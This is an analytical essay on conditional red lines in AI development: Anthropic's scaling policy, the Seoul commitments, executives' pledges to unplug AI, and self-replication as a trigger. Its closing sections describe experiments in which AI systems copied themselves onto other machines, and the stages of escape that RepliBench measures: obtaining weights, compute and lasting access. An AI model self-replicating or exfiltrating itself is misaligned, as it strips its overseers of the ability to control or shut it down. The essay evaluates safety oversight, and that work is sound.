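# Conditional red lines in the AI and robotics industry, and whether companies keep them

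## What a conditional red line is and how to judge whether it was kept

A conditional red line is a company's public promise to do something specific if an AI system or a robot shows a specific capability. For example, Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude AI models, promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause scaling or delay the release of new models whenever its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Companies and their leaders have also made conditional promises to unplug a system, halt development, add safeguards, hold back a release or stop competing with a rival. Such promises are appealing partly because nobody knows in advance what the next model will be able to do, and a conditional promise restricts a company fairly little unless the worrying ability appears.

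It can be hard to say whether a company kept such a promise, because some readers focus on the commitment and others on its exceptions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because they had understood its commitment to pause as binding. They also point out that an escape clause had always made the pause conditional.

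### The five parts

A conditional red line has five parts, and the people who make one often don't specify all of them. Anthropic's 2023 policy included something on all five.

- The *trigger* is the capability or event that is supposed to bring the promised action into force. One of Anthropic's triggers was early signs of autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep the copies running without human help.
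- The *test* is the procedure for finding out whether a model has reached the trigger. Anthropic set the mark at 50% success across a list of tasks. It would test after every fourfold jump in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as raw computing power, and every three months besides.
- The *decider* is the person or body that rules on the result. Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, who would see that the company carried out the policy and report to the board each quarter.
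- The *promised act* was to stop training, and not to resume until Anthropic had defined the next level of safety measures and put the security part of them in place.
- The *exit clause* is wording that lets the company drop, change or delay the act. Anthropic foresaw a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would consult governments first.

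The hardest part is testing whether a model has reached the trigger. Ideally, a company defines the trigger precisely enough that two outsiders with the same evidence would agree on whether a model has reached it. Few dangerous abilities can be directly defined that way. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such promises in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His trigger is a model that can talk a novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He roughly quantifies this as a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months having a better than 10% chance of success with the model's help.

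Testers can't safely give such people the model and see whether they build the weapon, so they use substitutes, such as laboratory work with a harmless organism or, far more often, questions about chemistry and biology. These are easier than building a weapon, so a low score suggests that the model is unlikely to be much help with one, but a high score means only that the test can't rule out the danger. Scores can also be too low because the model was prompted poorly, or too high because it had memorized the answers. Some companies therefore leave a buffer and act when the tests suggest that the trigger is near. Anthropic designed its 2023 tests to give a warning before a model reached the trigger, aiming for a sixfold margin in effective compute.

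Even when a red line has a good test, whoever interprets the result can set it aside. Under Anthropic's 2023 procedure, if a model tripped a test, the company would stop training it while working out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic would write new tests and resume training. The board had to approve the resulting policy change, but Anthropic did not specify in the procedure who would decide whether the test had been too cautious.

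### Flat bans, and three strengths of promise

A flat ban rules something out regardless of test results. For example, a robot maker's pledge never to arm its machines applies without any measurement of what they can do. A conditional red line allows development to continue if the necessary safeguards are in place. Anthropic said its goal was "not to prohibit development" of stronger models but to make their use safe. The distinction is less clear when the safeguards do not exist. A company that promises to pause until it can contain a model that might cause human extinction has, in practice, promised to pause indefinitely.

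How firmly a promise binds depends on where the company made it. A remark in an interview is the weakest kind. It usually comes without a test or anyone assigned to judge it, and the speaker can abandon it without telling anyone. A published company policy has an official text, dated versions and often a named officer in charge, though the company can still rewrite it. The strongest kind is backed by law. In California, Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But the company writes the framework, so if a promise in it is vague, the legal duty to keep it may do little to restrict the company.

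### Where the written form came from

The written form grew out of work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Anthropic drew on METR's advice and published its policy on September 19, 2023, a week before METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR wanted a company to settle which capabilities would be too dangerous to handle with its current protections, what those protections had to include, how it would catch warning signs, whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could verify any of this. METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought the alarm was premature, since development would stop only where tests found danger. A month later, METR revised its RSP page after readers worried that it would seem to offer conditional pauses in place of an immediate global one,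 or company policies in place of regulation.

Anthropic built its version around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards modeled loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It placed its own models of the time at ASL-2, defined ASL-3, and promised to define ASL-4 before training any model that needed ASL-3. Anthropic had therefore promised to pause at the higher levels before it had written down what would trigger a pause there. The company compared this to building an airplane while flying it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a summary for the British government, Anthropic still called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

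Karnofsky, who later led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, called the general form an "if-then commitment", a term he credits to an earlier paper and that policy people now use. Such a commitment runs: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The company adds that it will delay release or development if the mitigations are not ready. Karnofsky argues, much as METR does, that people who expect the capability soon get real safeguards soon, while people who expect it late or never lose little beyond the cost of testing.

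He also acknowledged that it will probably never be possible to show beyond doubt that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and that conditional red lines are poorly suited to harms that build up from many small incidents. He did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, so he wanted regulation to follow. Until it did, he thought companies could include an escape clause that applied if a less careful rival was close to overtaking them.

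At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, xAI and China's Zhipu, made a collective promise of this kind, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below those thresholds.

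Of the five parts, the signatories agreed on the promised act and left each company to define its own trigger, test and decider. They agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. They also agreed that their approaches "may evolve" if they explained the changes publicly, which gives them ample room to back out. The British announcement, UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), mostly praises the promise, but the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio says in it that regulation would have to accompany the promise. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, go further in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, arguing that testing models is meaningless unless someone has the power to block a release.

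One part of the Seoul promise is easy to check because it specified a document and a deadline. Each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Ten of the sixteen had one by December 2025, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the other six, IBM had summarized its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published none.

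### What a safety framework contains

Counting Magic and NVIDIA, which were not among the original sixteen, twelve companies had a frontier safety framework. This is a published policy that links levels of AI capability to safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025. The right-hand column of the table shows which part of a promise each of METR's elements mainly supplies.

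| Element | Companies that have it, of twelve | Part of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Trigger |
| Testing that draws out a model's full ability | 7 | Test |
| Set times for testing | 9 | Test |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 | Decider |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 | Promised act |
| Safeguards on release | 12 | Promised act |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Promised act |
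| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Promised act |
| Rules for updating the framework | 12 | Exit clause |

All twelve companies had explained how they might change their frameworks. Four of them (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) had set no conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

The counts also make some companies' commitments look firmer than they are. OpenAI and NVIDIA are both among the eight with conditions for halting development. OpenAI wrote that at its Critical threshold, the higher of its two, it would "halt further development" until it had specified good enough safeguards. NVIDIA wrote of "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but the passage METR quotes gives no indication of when that would be. For Google DeepMind, METR quotes examples of when the company would consider a risk acceptable, so readers have to infer that it would otherwise stop.

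All of these companies leave the decision to insiders. At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk after hearing from an internal advisory group. Microsoft leaves the decision to executive officers, Cohere to its chief scientist and Naver to its board. They also have no common standard to apply. In the March 2025 edition of the same comparison, METR noted that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk.

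### Six verdicts

Once the five parts are on the table, a promise can end in one of six ways.

- *Kept*: a model reached the trigger and the company did what it had promised, in full and on time. A company that acts early because it cannot rule the trigger out has kept its promise too.
- *Kept in part*: the company did some of what it had promised, or did it late.
- *Rewritten before it fell due*: the company changed or withdrew the promise before any model reached the trigger.
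- *Reached and not acted on*: a model reached the trigger and the promised act did not follow.
- *Not yet tested*: the promise stands and no model has reached the trigger. What remains untested is the promise; the company may have tested its models many times.
- *Cannot be judged*: the wording is too loose, or the evidence too private, for an outsider to tell.

A company that uses its exit clause as the clause allows has not broken its word. But the promised act still did not happen, so the verdict is "reached and not acted on", with the exit clause noted beside it. Neither point settles whether the company behaved well, since the promise itself may have been foolish. Williams and Freund think that, on balance, a company does better to drop a promise openly than to hold on to one it would not follow in practice.

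To see how the verdicts work, suppose a maker of household robots announces that if one of its robots can open locked doors without a key, it will stop selling that robot until it has removed the ability. This trigger is impossible to measure as stated, since any robot given enough time will eventually open some lock, so the company adds a test. An outside locksmith gives the robot twenty common door locks and ten minutes for each, and opening ten counts as reaching the trigger. The chief engineer rules on the result within two weeks. The promised act is to stop all sales, but an exit clause lets the company keep selling if a rival's robot that is already on sale has opened ten locks in the same test.

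In spring the robot opens four locks, fewer than the ten that would trigger the promise, so sales continue and the promise is not yet tested. In autumn, after a software update, it opens twelve. The company stops selling to households but keeps shipping to hotels. Since it had promised to end all sales, it has kept the promise in part. If it had instead raised the threshold from ten locks to fifteen over the summer, it would have rewritten the promise before it fell due, even if its reasons were sound. If it had raised the threshold the morning after the locksmith's report, with the robots still on sale, the verdict would be "reached and not acted on". The verdict would be the same if the company had kept selling because a rival's robot had passed the test, but the exit clause would appear beside it.

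The chief engineer might also find that three of the twelve locks were faulty, which lowers the score to nine. If the company publishes the locksmith's recordings, anyone can judge whether those three locks were faulty. Otherwise, outsiders have only the word of an employee whose company would lose its income under one of the two possible answers, so they cannot judge whether the promise was kept.

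Suppose instead that the founder had put nothing in writing and had only told an interviewer that she would "pull the plug" if the robots ever started letting themselves in. She would not have specified how many entries it would take, what counts as an entry, or what she would shut down. Unless she actually shut something down, we could not tell from anything the robots did whether she had kept her word.

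## What executives said they would do, and what they left undefined

Executives have made some of their promises about dangerous AI in interviews, where they don't have to supply all five parts. The table lists eight statements that four executives made between 2023 and 2026, though several are closer to warnings than promises.

| Speaker and post at the time | Date | Trigger | Promised act | Who would act | Could outsiders test the trigger? |
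|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of Inflection AI | September 2023 | AI that rewrites its own code without oversight | Rule it out, or perhaps license it | Not stated, though a license implies a government | Partly |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | By September 2023 | None | Develop advanced AI cautiously | Not stated | There is nothing to test |
| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | April 2024 | A "qualitative change" in what a model can do | Keep the model closed | Meta | No |
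| Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google | May 2024 | AI agents that communicate in ways people cannot understand | Perhaps pull the plug | Not stated | Partly |
| Eric Schmidt | December 2024 | A system that can improve itself | "Seriously think about" unplugging it | "Somebody" | No |
| Mark Zuckerberg | July 2025 | Superintelligence that raises new safety concerns | Be careful about what to release openly | Meta | No |
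| Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI | December 2025 | A system that could run away from people, without proof that it will stay safe | Stop developing it | Microsoft | No |
| Mark Zuckerberg | August 2026 | "Any indication of harmful behavior" from self-improving AI | "Coordinate and adjust" | All AI labs | No |

Half of these statements concern AI that improves itself. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still, with little human work. None of the speakers defined how much self-improvement would count, and by the end of 2025 two of them disagreed about whether it had started.

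### Schmidt and the plug

Google's founders hired Eric Schmidt in 2001 to help them run the company. He had left by the time he talked about unplugging AI, so he could not have unplugged the company's systems himself.

He was most tentative in *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, a May 2024 interview in Noema. He described AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, working together and perhaps developing a private language. "Pull the plug? Literally unplug the computer?" he asked. He thought "the limit" was agents communicating and acting in ways people do not understand, and he expected to be living with them within five years.

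The interviewer, Nathan Gardels, asked how and when anyone would pull the plug. Schmidt replied that Western governments had set up institutes to monitor advanced models, and that well-run companies would behave responsibly because they had to worry about shareholders and lawsuits. He also expected AI systems to police other AI systems, since people could not do it alone. Schmidt gave a reasonable account of who might notice a problem but did not say who would switch a system off.

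Schmidt was much firmer in a talk at Harvard, part of which Nikola transcribed on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that once computers start talking to each other in a language of their own, "We're going to unplug them all." He didn't explain who "we" were, but he predicted a serious regulatory response when recursive self-improvement begins, so he may have meant governments.

The best-known version comes from a television interview on December 15, 2024, which ABC News posted as *Chinese AI technology has caught up at a 'remarkable' speed*. Schmidt said that when a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". George Stephanopoulos asked whether such a system might be able to prevent that. Schmidt answered that "somebody" had better have a hand on the plug, metaphorically.

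The rest of the ABC News transcript makes it hard to see when Schmidt would want anyone to pull the plug on an AI system. He predicted that AI systems might begin doing their own research within a year or two. A country could then go from a thousand human scientists to a million artificial ones, and its competitors would struggle to catch up. He said it was crucial that America win this race. Stephanopoulos asked what he would do as emperor of the world for an hour. Schmidt said he would make sure the West won, with more money and hardware, and then build a second AI system to watch the first. He did not mention unplugging in that answer. Unless the million AI scientists did no AI research, the winning country would be running the kind of system he had talked about unplugging.

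In a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post, Schmidt also said that AI is "not stoppable or controllable by any government or any single individual corporation". If he is right, several governments or companies would have to act together to pull the plug. Doing so would also be physically difficult, because powerful AI systems run across many computers and have no single plug, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

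The private language is the easier of his two triggers to test. Testers could show people the agents' messages to each other and ask them to predict what the agents will do next. If people who read the messages predict no better than people who don't, the agents are communicating in a way we can't follow. The other trigger, "can self-improve", could mean anything from a model that fixes a bug in its own training code to one that designs its successor unaided, and a company could build the first kind of model years before the second.

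The verdict is "cannot be judged". The promise made on ABC was to think seriously, and even with an agreed trigger, any company could claim to have done that.

In Schmidt's defense, he was a former executive talking to a Sunday-morning audience, and he never claimed to be setting policy. He told viewers which ability worried him and roughly when to expect it, which is useful coming from someone who knows the industry. He also said that technologists like him should not make these decisions alone.

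### What Suleyman promised for Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and then the startup Inflection AI, told *MIT Technology Review* while at Inflection that developers should rule out recursive self-improvement. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder has a simple solution* (2023) reported the remark on September 19, the day Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Suleyman said an AI should not "update its own code without you having oversight", and that perhaps the activity should require a license, as handling anthrax does.

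This is closer to a flat ban than to a conditional red line, and it's one of the more testable statements in the table. An inspector could find out whether a person approves each change an AI makes to its own code, but would have more trouble finding out whether that person understands the change. Suleyman was not asking anyone to slow down. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he saw no evidence of a trajectory toward runaway self-improvement that would require it.

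After he moved to Microsoft, he described a trigger that would be much harder to meet. Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI chief warns future systems may need "military-grade intervention"* quotes him on a system that can improve itself recursively, set its own goals, act autonomously and gather its own resources. He said such a system might exist in five to ten years and that stopping it would take military force. An AI that rapidly improved itself to pursue goals its developers had chosen would not fit this description, but it would break the rule he proposed in 2023 if nobody was supervising it.

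Suleyman made his clearest promise in December 2025, in an interview with Bloomberg (2025). A month earlier, Microsoft had unveiled a team to build superintelligence, which he defined as AI that can learn any new task and do every task better than all humans combined. He said that Microsoft would stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us" until it could prove that the system would remain safe. Of the eight statements in the table, this is the closest to a real commitment, because Suleyman was running the laboratory in question and named a sacrifice it would make.

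The promise depends on two phrases that he left undefined. The first is "prove that it will remain safe". Karnofsky's doubt that anyone can prove a model harmless applies here too, so a strict reading would bar Microsoft from ever continuing with such a system. The second is "potential to run away". Microsoft can always avoid the promise by concluding that the system it is building has no such potential.

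Suleyman also weakened the promise within a few minutes. Bloomberg's interviewer asked whether he meant that Microsoft would not release a superintelligence tool until the company was confident it could control it. "Yeah, I think that's right," he said. But a company that only withholds release can keep developing the system in private, where it might still escape control.

He did offer the start of a test, listing three abilities that raise the risk: setting goals, improving code and acting autonomously. He wanted companies to make "proactive declarations" about how close they were to each. He saw no sign that AI systems were improving themselves or operating autonomously, and thought these abilities would emerge in perhaps five or ten years.

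Less than five months earlier, Zuckerberg had written in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that his company was seeing "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was slow but "undeniable". Suleyman may not have believed him, or may have thought that slow improvement with engineers in charge did not count. Either way, the heads of two large AI programs disagreed about whether self-improvement had begun. No one can enforce a promise that depends on self-improvement until the term is defined.

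Microsoft had already made a promise similar to Suleyman's in the Seoul commitments, though he thought his position was new to the industry. The company's written safety framework also sets conditions for halting development. These two documents are a better starting point than his remarks for holding Microsoft to account.

Suleyman said no system had come near the trigger, which would make the promise "not yet tested". But outsiders would need those declarations, and evidence for them, to confirm this, so for them the promise "cannot be judged". Bloomberg reported one industry watcher's suggestion that Suleyman's approach might conflict with Microsoft's need to justify its spending on AI. If it does, the loose wording will make it easier for Microsoft to put the spending first. Still, he volunteered a firmer line than the question required. He cannot now easily argue that a company has no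 duty to stop, and critics can quote him if Microsoft doesn't.

### Caution without a condition

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Suleyman and stayed on to run it, made a statement that is even harder to test. By 2023 he had said that companies should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities, "in a cautious manner using the scientific method". Business Insider quotes him alongside Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said that the way to avoid "runaway AI" is to start with uses in which people are unquestionably in charge.

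In these remarks, the two men described how they thought companies should work. Neither named an ability that would make his company change course, so DeepMind's later models could not have triggered any promise Hassabis made here. Any laboratory, careful or careless, could claim to follow his advice, and outsiders could not check the claim without seeing its experiments. The verdict is again "cannot be judged", but it would be unfair to treat this as an evasion, because he was recommending a method, and researchers can take a method seriously without having chosen a stopping point.

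### Zuckerberg and open models

Mark Zuckerberg's condition is the most useful to study because it concerned something Meta was already doing. Meta had been publishing the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, of its Llama models. Zuckerberg calls this practice open source. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and modify it, and Meta cannot take them back.

Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta strongly favored open release but had not committed to releasing everything (Zuckerberg and Patel, *Interview with Dwarkesh Patel on Llama 3*, 2024). He said that if there was "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of", and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible, Meta wouldn't release it.

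Patel asked Zuckerberg what kind of change he meant. Zuckerberg found it hard to answer in the abstract. He thought the main issue was which of a model's harmful behaviors Meta would be unable to mitigate. Meta had learned to recognize 18 or 19 categories of harm from running its social networks, and it had built AI systems to catch them. Zuckerberg expected people to eventually work out a similar list for AI models.

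Patel saw a difficulty with this. Developers often make a model safer by fine-tuning it, or giving it extra training, for instance to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who has the weights can train the refusals away again. Patel asked how Meta would mitigate the harm if a future model could look at a petri dish and explain why a smallpox sample had failed to grow. Zuckerberg agreed that people acting in bad faith would try to remove the safeguards, and that this was a problem. It is a serious problem for his condition, which depends on whether Meta can mitigate a harm, because Meta gives up much of its power to do so when it publishes the weights.

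He argued for publishing them anyway mainly because he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having by far the strongest AI than about everyone having a strong one. He compared this to computer security. A hacker who could travel back a year or two, knowing all the flaws discovered since, could break into almost anything. But if banks and hospitals have equally good AI, they can find and repair the same flaws first. Patel asked whether biological weapons work that way. Zuckerberg said he didn't know that everything did, and suggested leaving some knowledge out of a model's training. Much of the case for open release depends on whether defenders can respond as quickly to biological threats as to software flaws, and vaccinating a city takes much longer than installing a software patch at a hospital.

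Patel tried once more, asking what Meta would do if a model in training lied to its developers. Zuckerberg replied that he mostly saw hallucinations, the false statements that models make by mistake, and that lies might be hard to tell apart from them. He said Meta would look at what it and outside researchers observed and then "make our assessment".

Meta kept publishing weights, releasing Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and the first two Llama 4 models in 2025. In a second interview that year, Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, Zuckerberg said Meta was building an AI research agent specifically to advance Llama. He found the case that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion "pretty compelling", but expected construction, energy supply and the time experiments take to slow it down.

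In the July 2025 letter that mentioned self-improvement, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without releasing the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had said the Muse family would later include open models.

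On August 10, 2026, Meta opened the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and said it would release those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2, open weights were still only a plan, according to van Weelie's *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

When Meta kept Muse Spark closed, it did what Zuckerberg had said in 2024 it would do in the event of a worrying change. But in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a letter published the same day as Muse Glimmer, he said the company was returning to open releases because its new laboratory was now "up and running". He did not say that an earlier model had been too dangerous to publish, or that a danger had since passed. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported the return together with Zuckerberg's complaint that American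 restrictions were helping foreign labs. Outsiders cannot distinguish a model kept closed for commercial reasons from one kept closed out of caution, so this promise "cannot be judged" either.

The August letter makes it less likely that Meta would withhold a model in future. Zuckerberg now sees withholding as dangerous in itself, and he describes labs "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves" as the most dangerous scenario for the balance of power between people and AI. One of his new conditions is that if harmful examples begin to emerge from the use of AI in biology or chemistry, "we should adjust our strategy". PPC Land, a marketing trade publication that went through the letter line by line, points out that he attached no threshold, monitoring or decision procedure to this. The condition also applies only after harm has begun, when the weights could already be on thousands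 of computers that Meta doesn't control.

Schmidt treats self-improvement as a reason to consider unplugging an AI system, but Zuckerberg treats it as necessary for staying in business. In Meta's letter, Zuckerberg argues that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that doesn't let its system direct substantial computing power toward doing so "will inherently fall behind". His safeguard is that people must direct the "significant majority" of the world's machine intelligence toward their own goals. He gives no figure, and PPC Land notes that he proposes no way to verify the split across companies. If a self-improving AI behaves harmfully, he says, the labs should "coordinate and adjust appropriately".

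Meta has since specified who decides, which was one of the missing parts. In 2024, the decision rested with whoever at Meta felt that a release would be irresponsible. Now the company's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. Zuckerberg wrote that it was in nobody's interest for him to be the sole decision-maker. He also acknowledged that Meta is a founder-controlled company, so it is unclear how often the directors will overrule him. Outsiders will be able to follow what the directors do if Meta publishes the criteria and the reviews.

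The best defense of Zuckerberg is that he was candid about how little he had promised. He told Patel that nobody should be dogmatic about technology this hard to predict, and Patel agreed that keeping options open was reasonable. If Zuckerberg had made up a threshold on the spot, it might well have been a bad one, and Meta would then have had to either follow it or break its word.

### One sentence that would have helped

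Zuckerberg could have made his promise testable without listing every possible danger. Patel had already handed him a suitable one, a model that helps someone grow a dangerous virus. He, or his staff the following week, might have added a sentence such as this:

> Meta will not release a model's weights if an outside laboratory removes the model's safeguards and finds that novices using it complete twice as many steps of a harmless virus-growing exercise as novices using a search engine.

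The sentence specifies a trigger, a test, a decider and what Meta promises to do. It also addresses Patel's objection about fine-tuning, because the laboratory removes the safeguards before testing, as a bad actor would. If novices with the model completed 40% more steps than the others, Meta could publish the weights and keep its word. If they completed three times as many and Meta published anyway, the verdict would be "reached and not acted on", and reaching it wouldn't require guessing what Meta's leaders had felt.

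A published result would also have cleared up the Muse Spark episode. If it had been below the line, we would know that this promise did not require Meta to keep the model closed and that Meta had some other reason. If it had been above the line, Meta could have shown that it kept its promise, and people could have asked in August what had changed before Meta opened the next model.

The sentence's threshold of twice as many steps is arbitrary, and a trial with real people takes time and money, which a company that values a two-month lead may be reluctant to spend. The sentence also covers only one danger. But Meta could have named that danger and still withheld a model because of another, so Zuckerberg could have given outsiders one promise to check while keeping nearly all the discretion he wanted.

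## Self-replication as a trigger

Self-replication, also called autonomous replication, is one of the few triggers that company leaders raised in public, wrote into their safety frameworks and later removed, while outsiders kept testing for it. A developer would struggle to switch off thousands of copies of a model running on other people's computers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised self-replication at a US Senate hearing on May 16, 2023 (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reported that he wanted a new agency to license any AI project above a certain scale of capability and to block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild". A model self-exfiltrates when it gets its own weights out of the company's computers.

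Altman's proposal was more specific than most of what executives have said in interviews. He named a trigger, called for a test, and wanted a government agency to decide. But he was asking Congress for a law, not promising anything for OpenAI. Companies that wrote the trigger into their own frameworks left the decision to themselves instead of a government agency.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed self-replication in a 2024 podcast interview, The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* He put the models of the day at ASL-2 and described ASL-4 as the level where models come "pretty close to being able to replicate and survive in the wild". Anthropic's written policy also set a lower threshold, with early signs of replication in a laboratory being enough for ASL-3. The two are consistent, but people use "self-replication" for both copying in a laboratory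 and surviving outside one, which are very different achievements.

### Into the frameworks and out again

The replication tasks that Anthropic listed in 2023 covered the basic skills a model would need to gather resources and survive in the real world, assuming nobody tried to stop it. Anthropic acknowledged that an ability shown only under this assumption was much less dangerous. If a model reached the trigger, Anthropic would have to protect the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and governments could do so only at significant expense. It would also hold back release until thorough testing found no risk of catastrophe.

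Anthropic used a more precise rule for Claude 3 in 2024. A model reached the boundary if it passed at least half of the tasks, and passing a task meant succeeding in one attempt out of ten. A model could therefore reach the boundary while failing 95% of its attempts. That is cautious for a warning line, but IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policies with government guidance, objects that it is hard to translate into a level of risk to society.

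Anthropic dropped the trigger that October. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) mentions replication only as an example of an ability that might deserve attention once a model can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic would reconsider its list of thresholds at that checkpoint, and aimed to have ASL-3 security more or less in place by then. One reader of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was unsettled that Anthropic had changed the threshold without explaining why. Anthropic removed replication from its ASL-3 thresholds altogether in the 2026 rewrite, as Air, Volkov and colleagues note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026).

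OpenAI set its trigger higher. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed "self-replication with minimal human instruction" as a Critical risk under Model Autonomy, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, split Model Autonomy into three parts. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, with thresholds that can delay a release or halt development. Long-range autonomy and "autonomous replication and adaptation" became Research Categories, which have no thresholds. OpenAI promised to keep studying them and to share summaries of its findings where feasible.

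OpenAI said it did not make self-replication a Tracked Category because the threat models, the accounts of how the ability would lead to harm, were "not yet sufficiently mature". OpenAI wants a Tracked Category to meet five criteria. The route to harm must be plausible, the ability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost), new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI did not specify which of these criteria self-replication failed to meet.

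Part of the difficulty comes from OpenAI's definition. A model meets it only if it survives, replicates, resists shutdown, acquires resources and commits crimes that together cause severe harm, all without using any ability that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. Since OpenAI tracks hacking under Cybersecurity, a model that spread by breaking into servers would seem to belong there. That leaves only models that cause severe harm without hacking, biological or chemical weapons, or AI research, so it isn't surprising that OpenAI found this threat hard to describe.

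OpenAI had a reasonable case for rewriting a vague threshold, and its Cybersecurity thresholds might cover some of the same models. But it let the promise lapse as models were getting closer to being able to replicate themselves, and in the same month that British government researchers published a detailed way to measure that ability. It could have kept a provisional threshold, such as a score on a list of tasks, until it had a better one. OpenAI mentions making replication a Tracked Category as a possible response, but doesn't say what finding would prompt it to do so.

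### Copying onto a prepared machine

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI could already replicate itself (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They connected two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to software that let them run commands on a computer. They told each system to replicate itself on the local device and then did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. In one failed trial, the system shut down its own model while trying to clear a conflict.

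In the second study, Pan and colleagues tested 32 systems, ten times each, and had them try to copy themselves into a separate container, a sealed-off virtual computer. Eleven succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded in 70% of trials. One model with only about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three of its ten trials. The researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the list the systems worked from, so the systems had to work out what was missing and install it.

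OpenAI and Google had tested stronger models and reported that they were far from being able to replicate themselves. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies failed to draw out what their models could do, and complain that the companies published too little about their methods for anyone to check. The complaint is fair, but the Fudan team also made the task easier by giving the systems a password, a machine with a suitable processor, and up to two hours without interference.

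It was a bit like asking an employee to move a program to a new computer that the IT department has already bought, plugged in and unlocked. A model acting on its own would also have to get the computer, set it up and gain access to it. The larger Qwen model that Air and colleagues used in 2026 needs two processors that together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, so each copy costs roughly $120 to $190 a day. A copy that can neither pay nor take over someone else's machine will stop when the rental company cuts it off. Even a copy that runs for free has to avoid notice or move before someone deletes it.

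Proprietary models such as Claude and GPT run on their developers' or cloud providers' computers, and a user's copy of the surrounding software still depends on those computers. Such a model would also have to steal its own weights before it could copy itself fully, which is why the Fudan team mostly chose downloadable models.

### Testing the skills one at a time

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built RepliBench to measure these missing skills. It has 20 groups of tasks covering four stages: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access afterward. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

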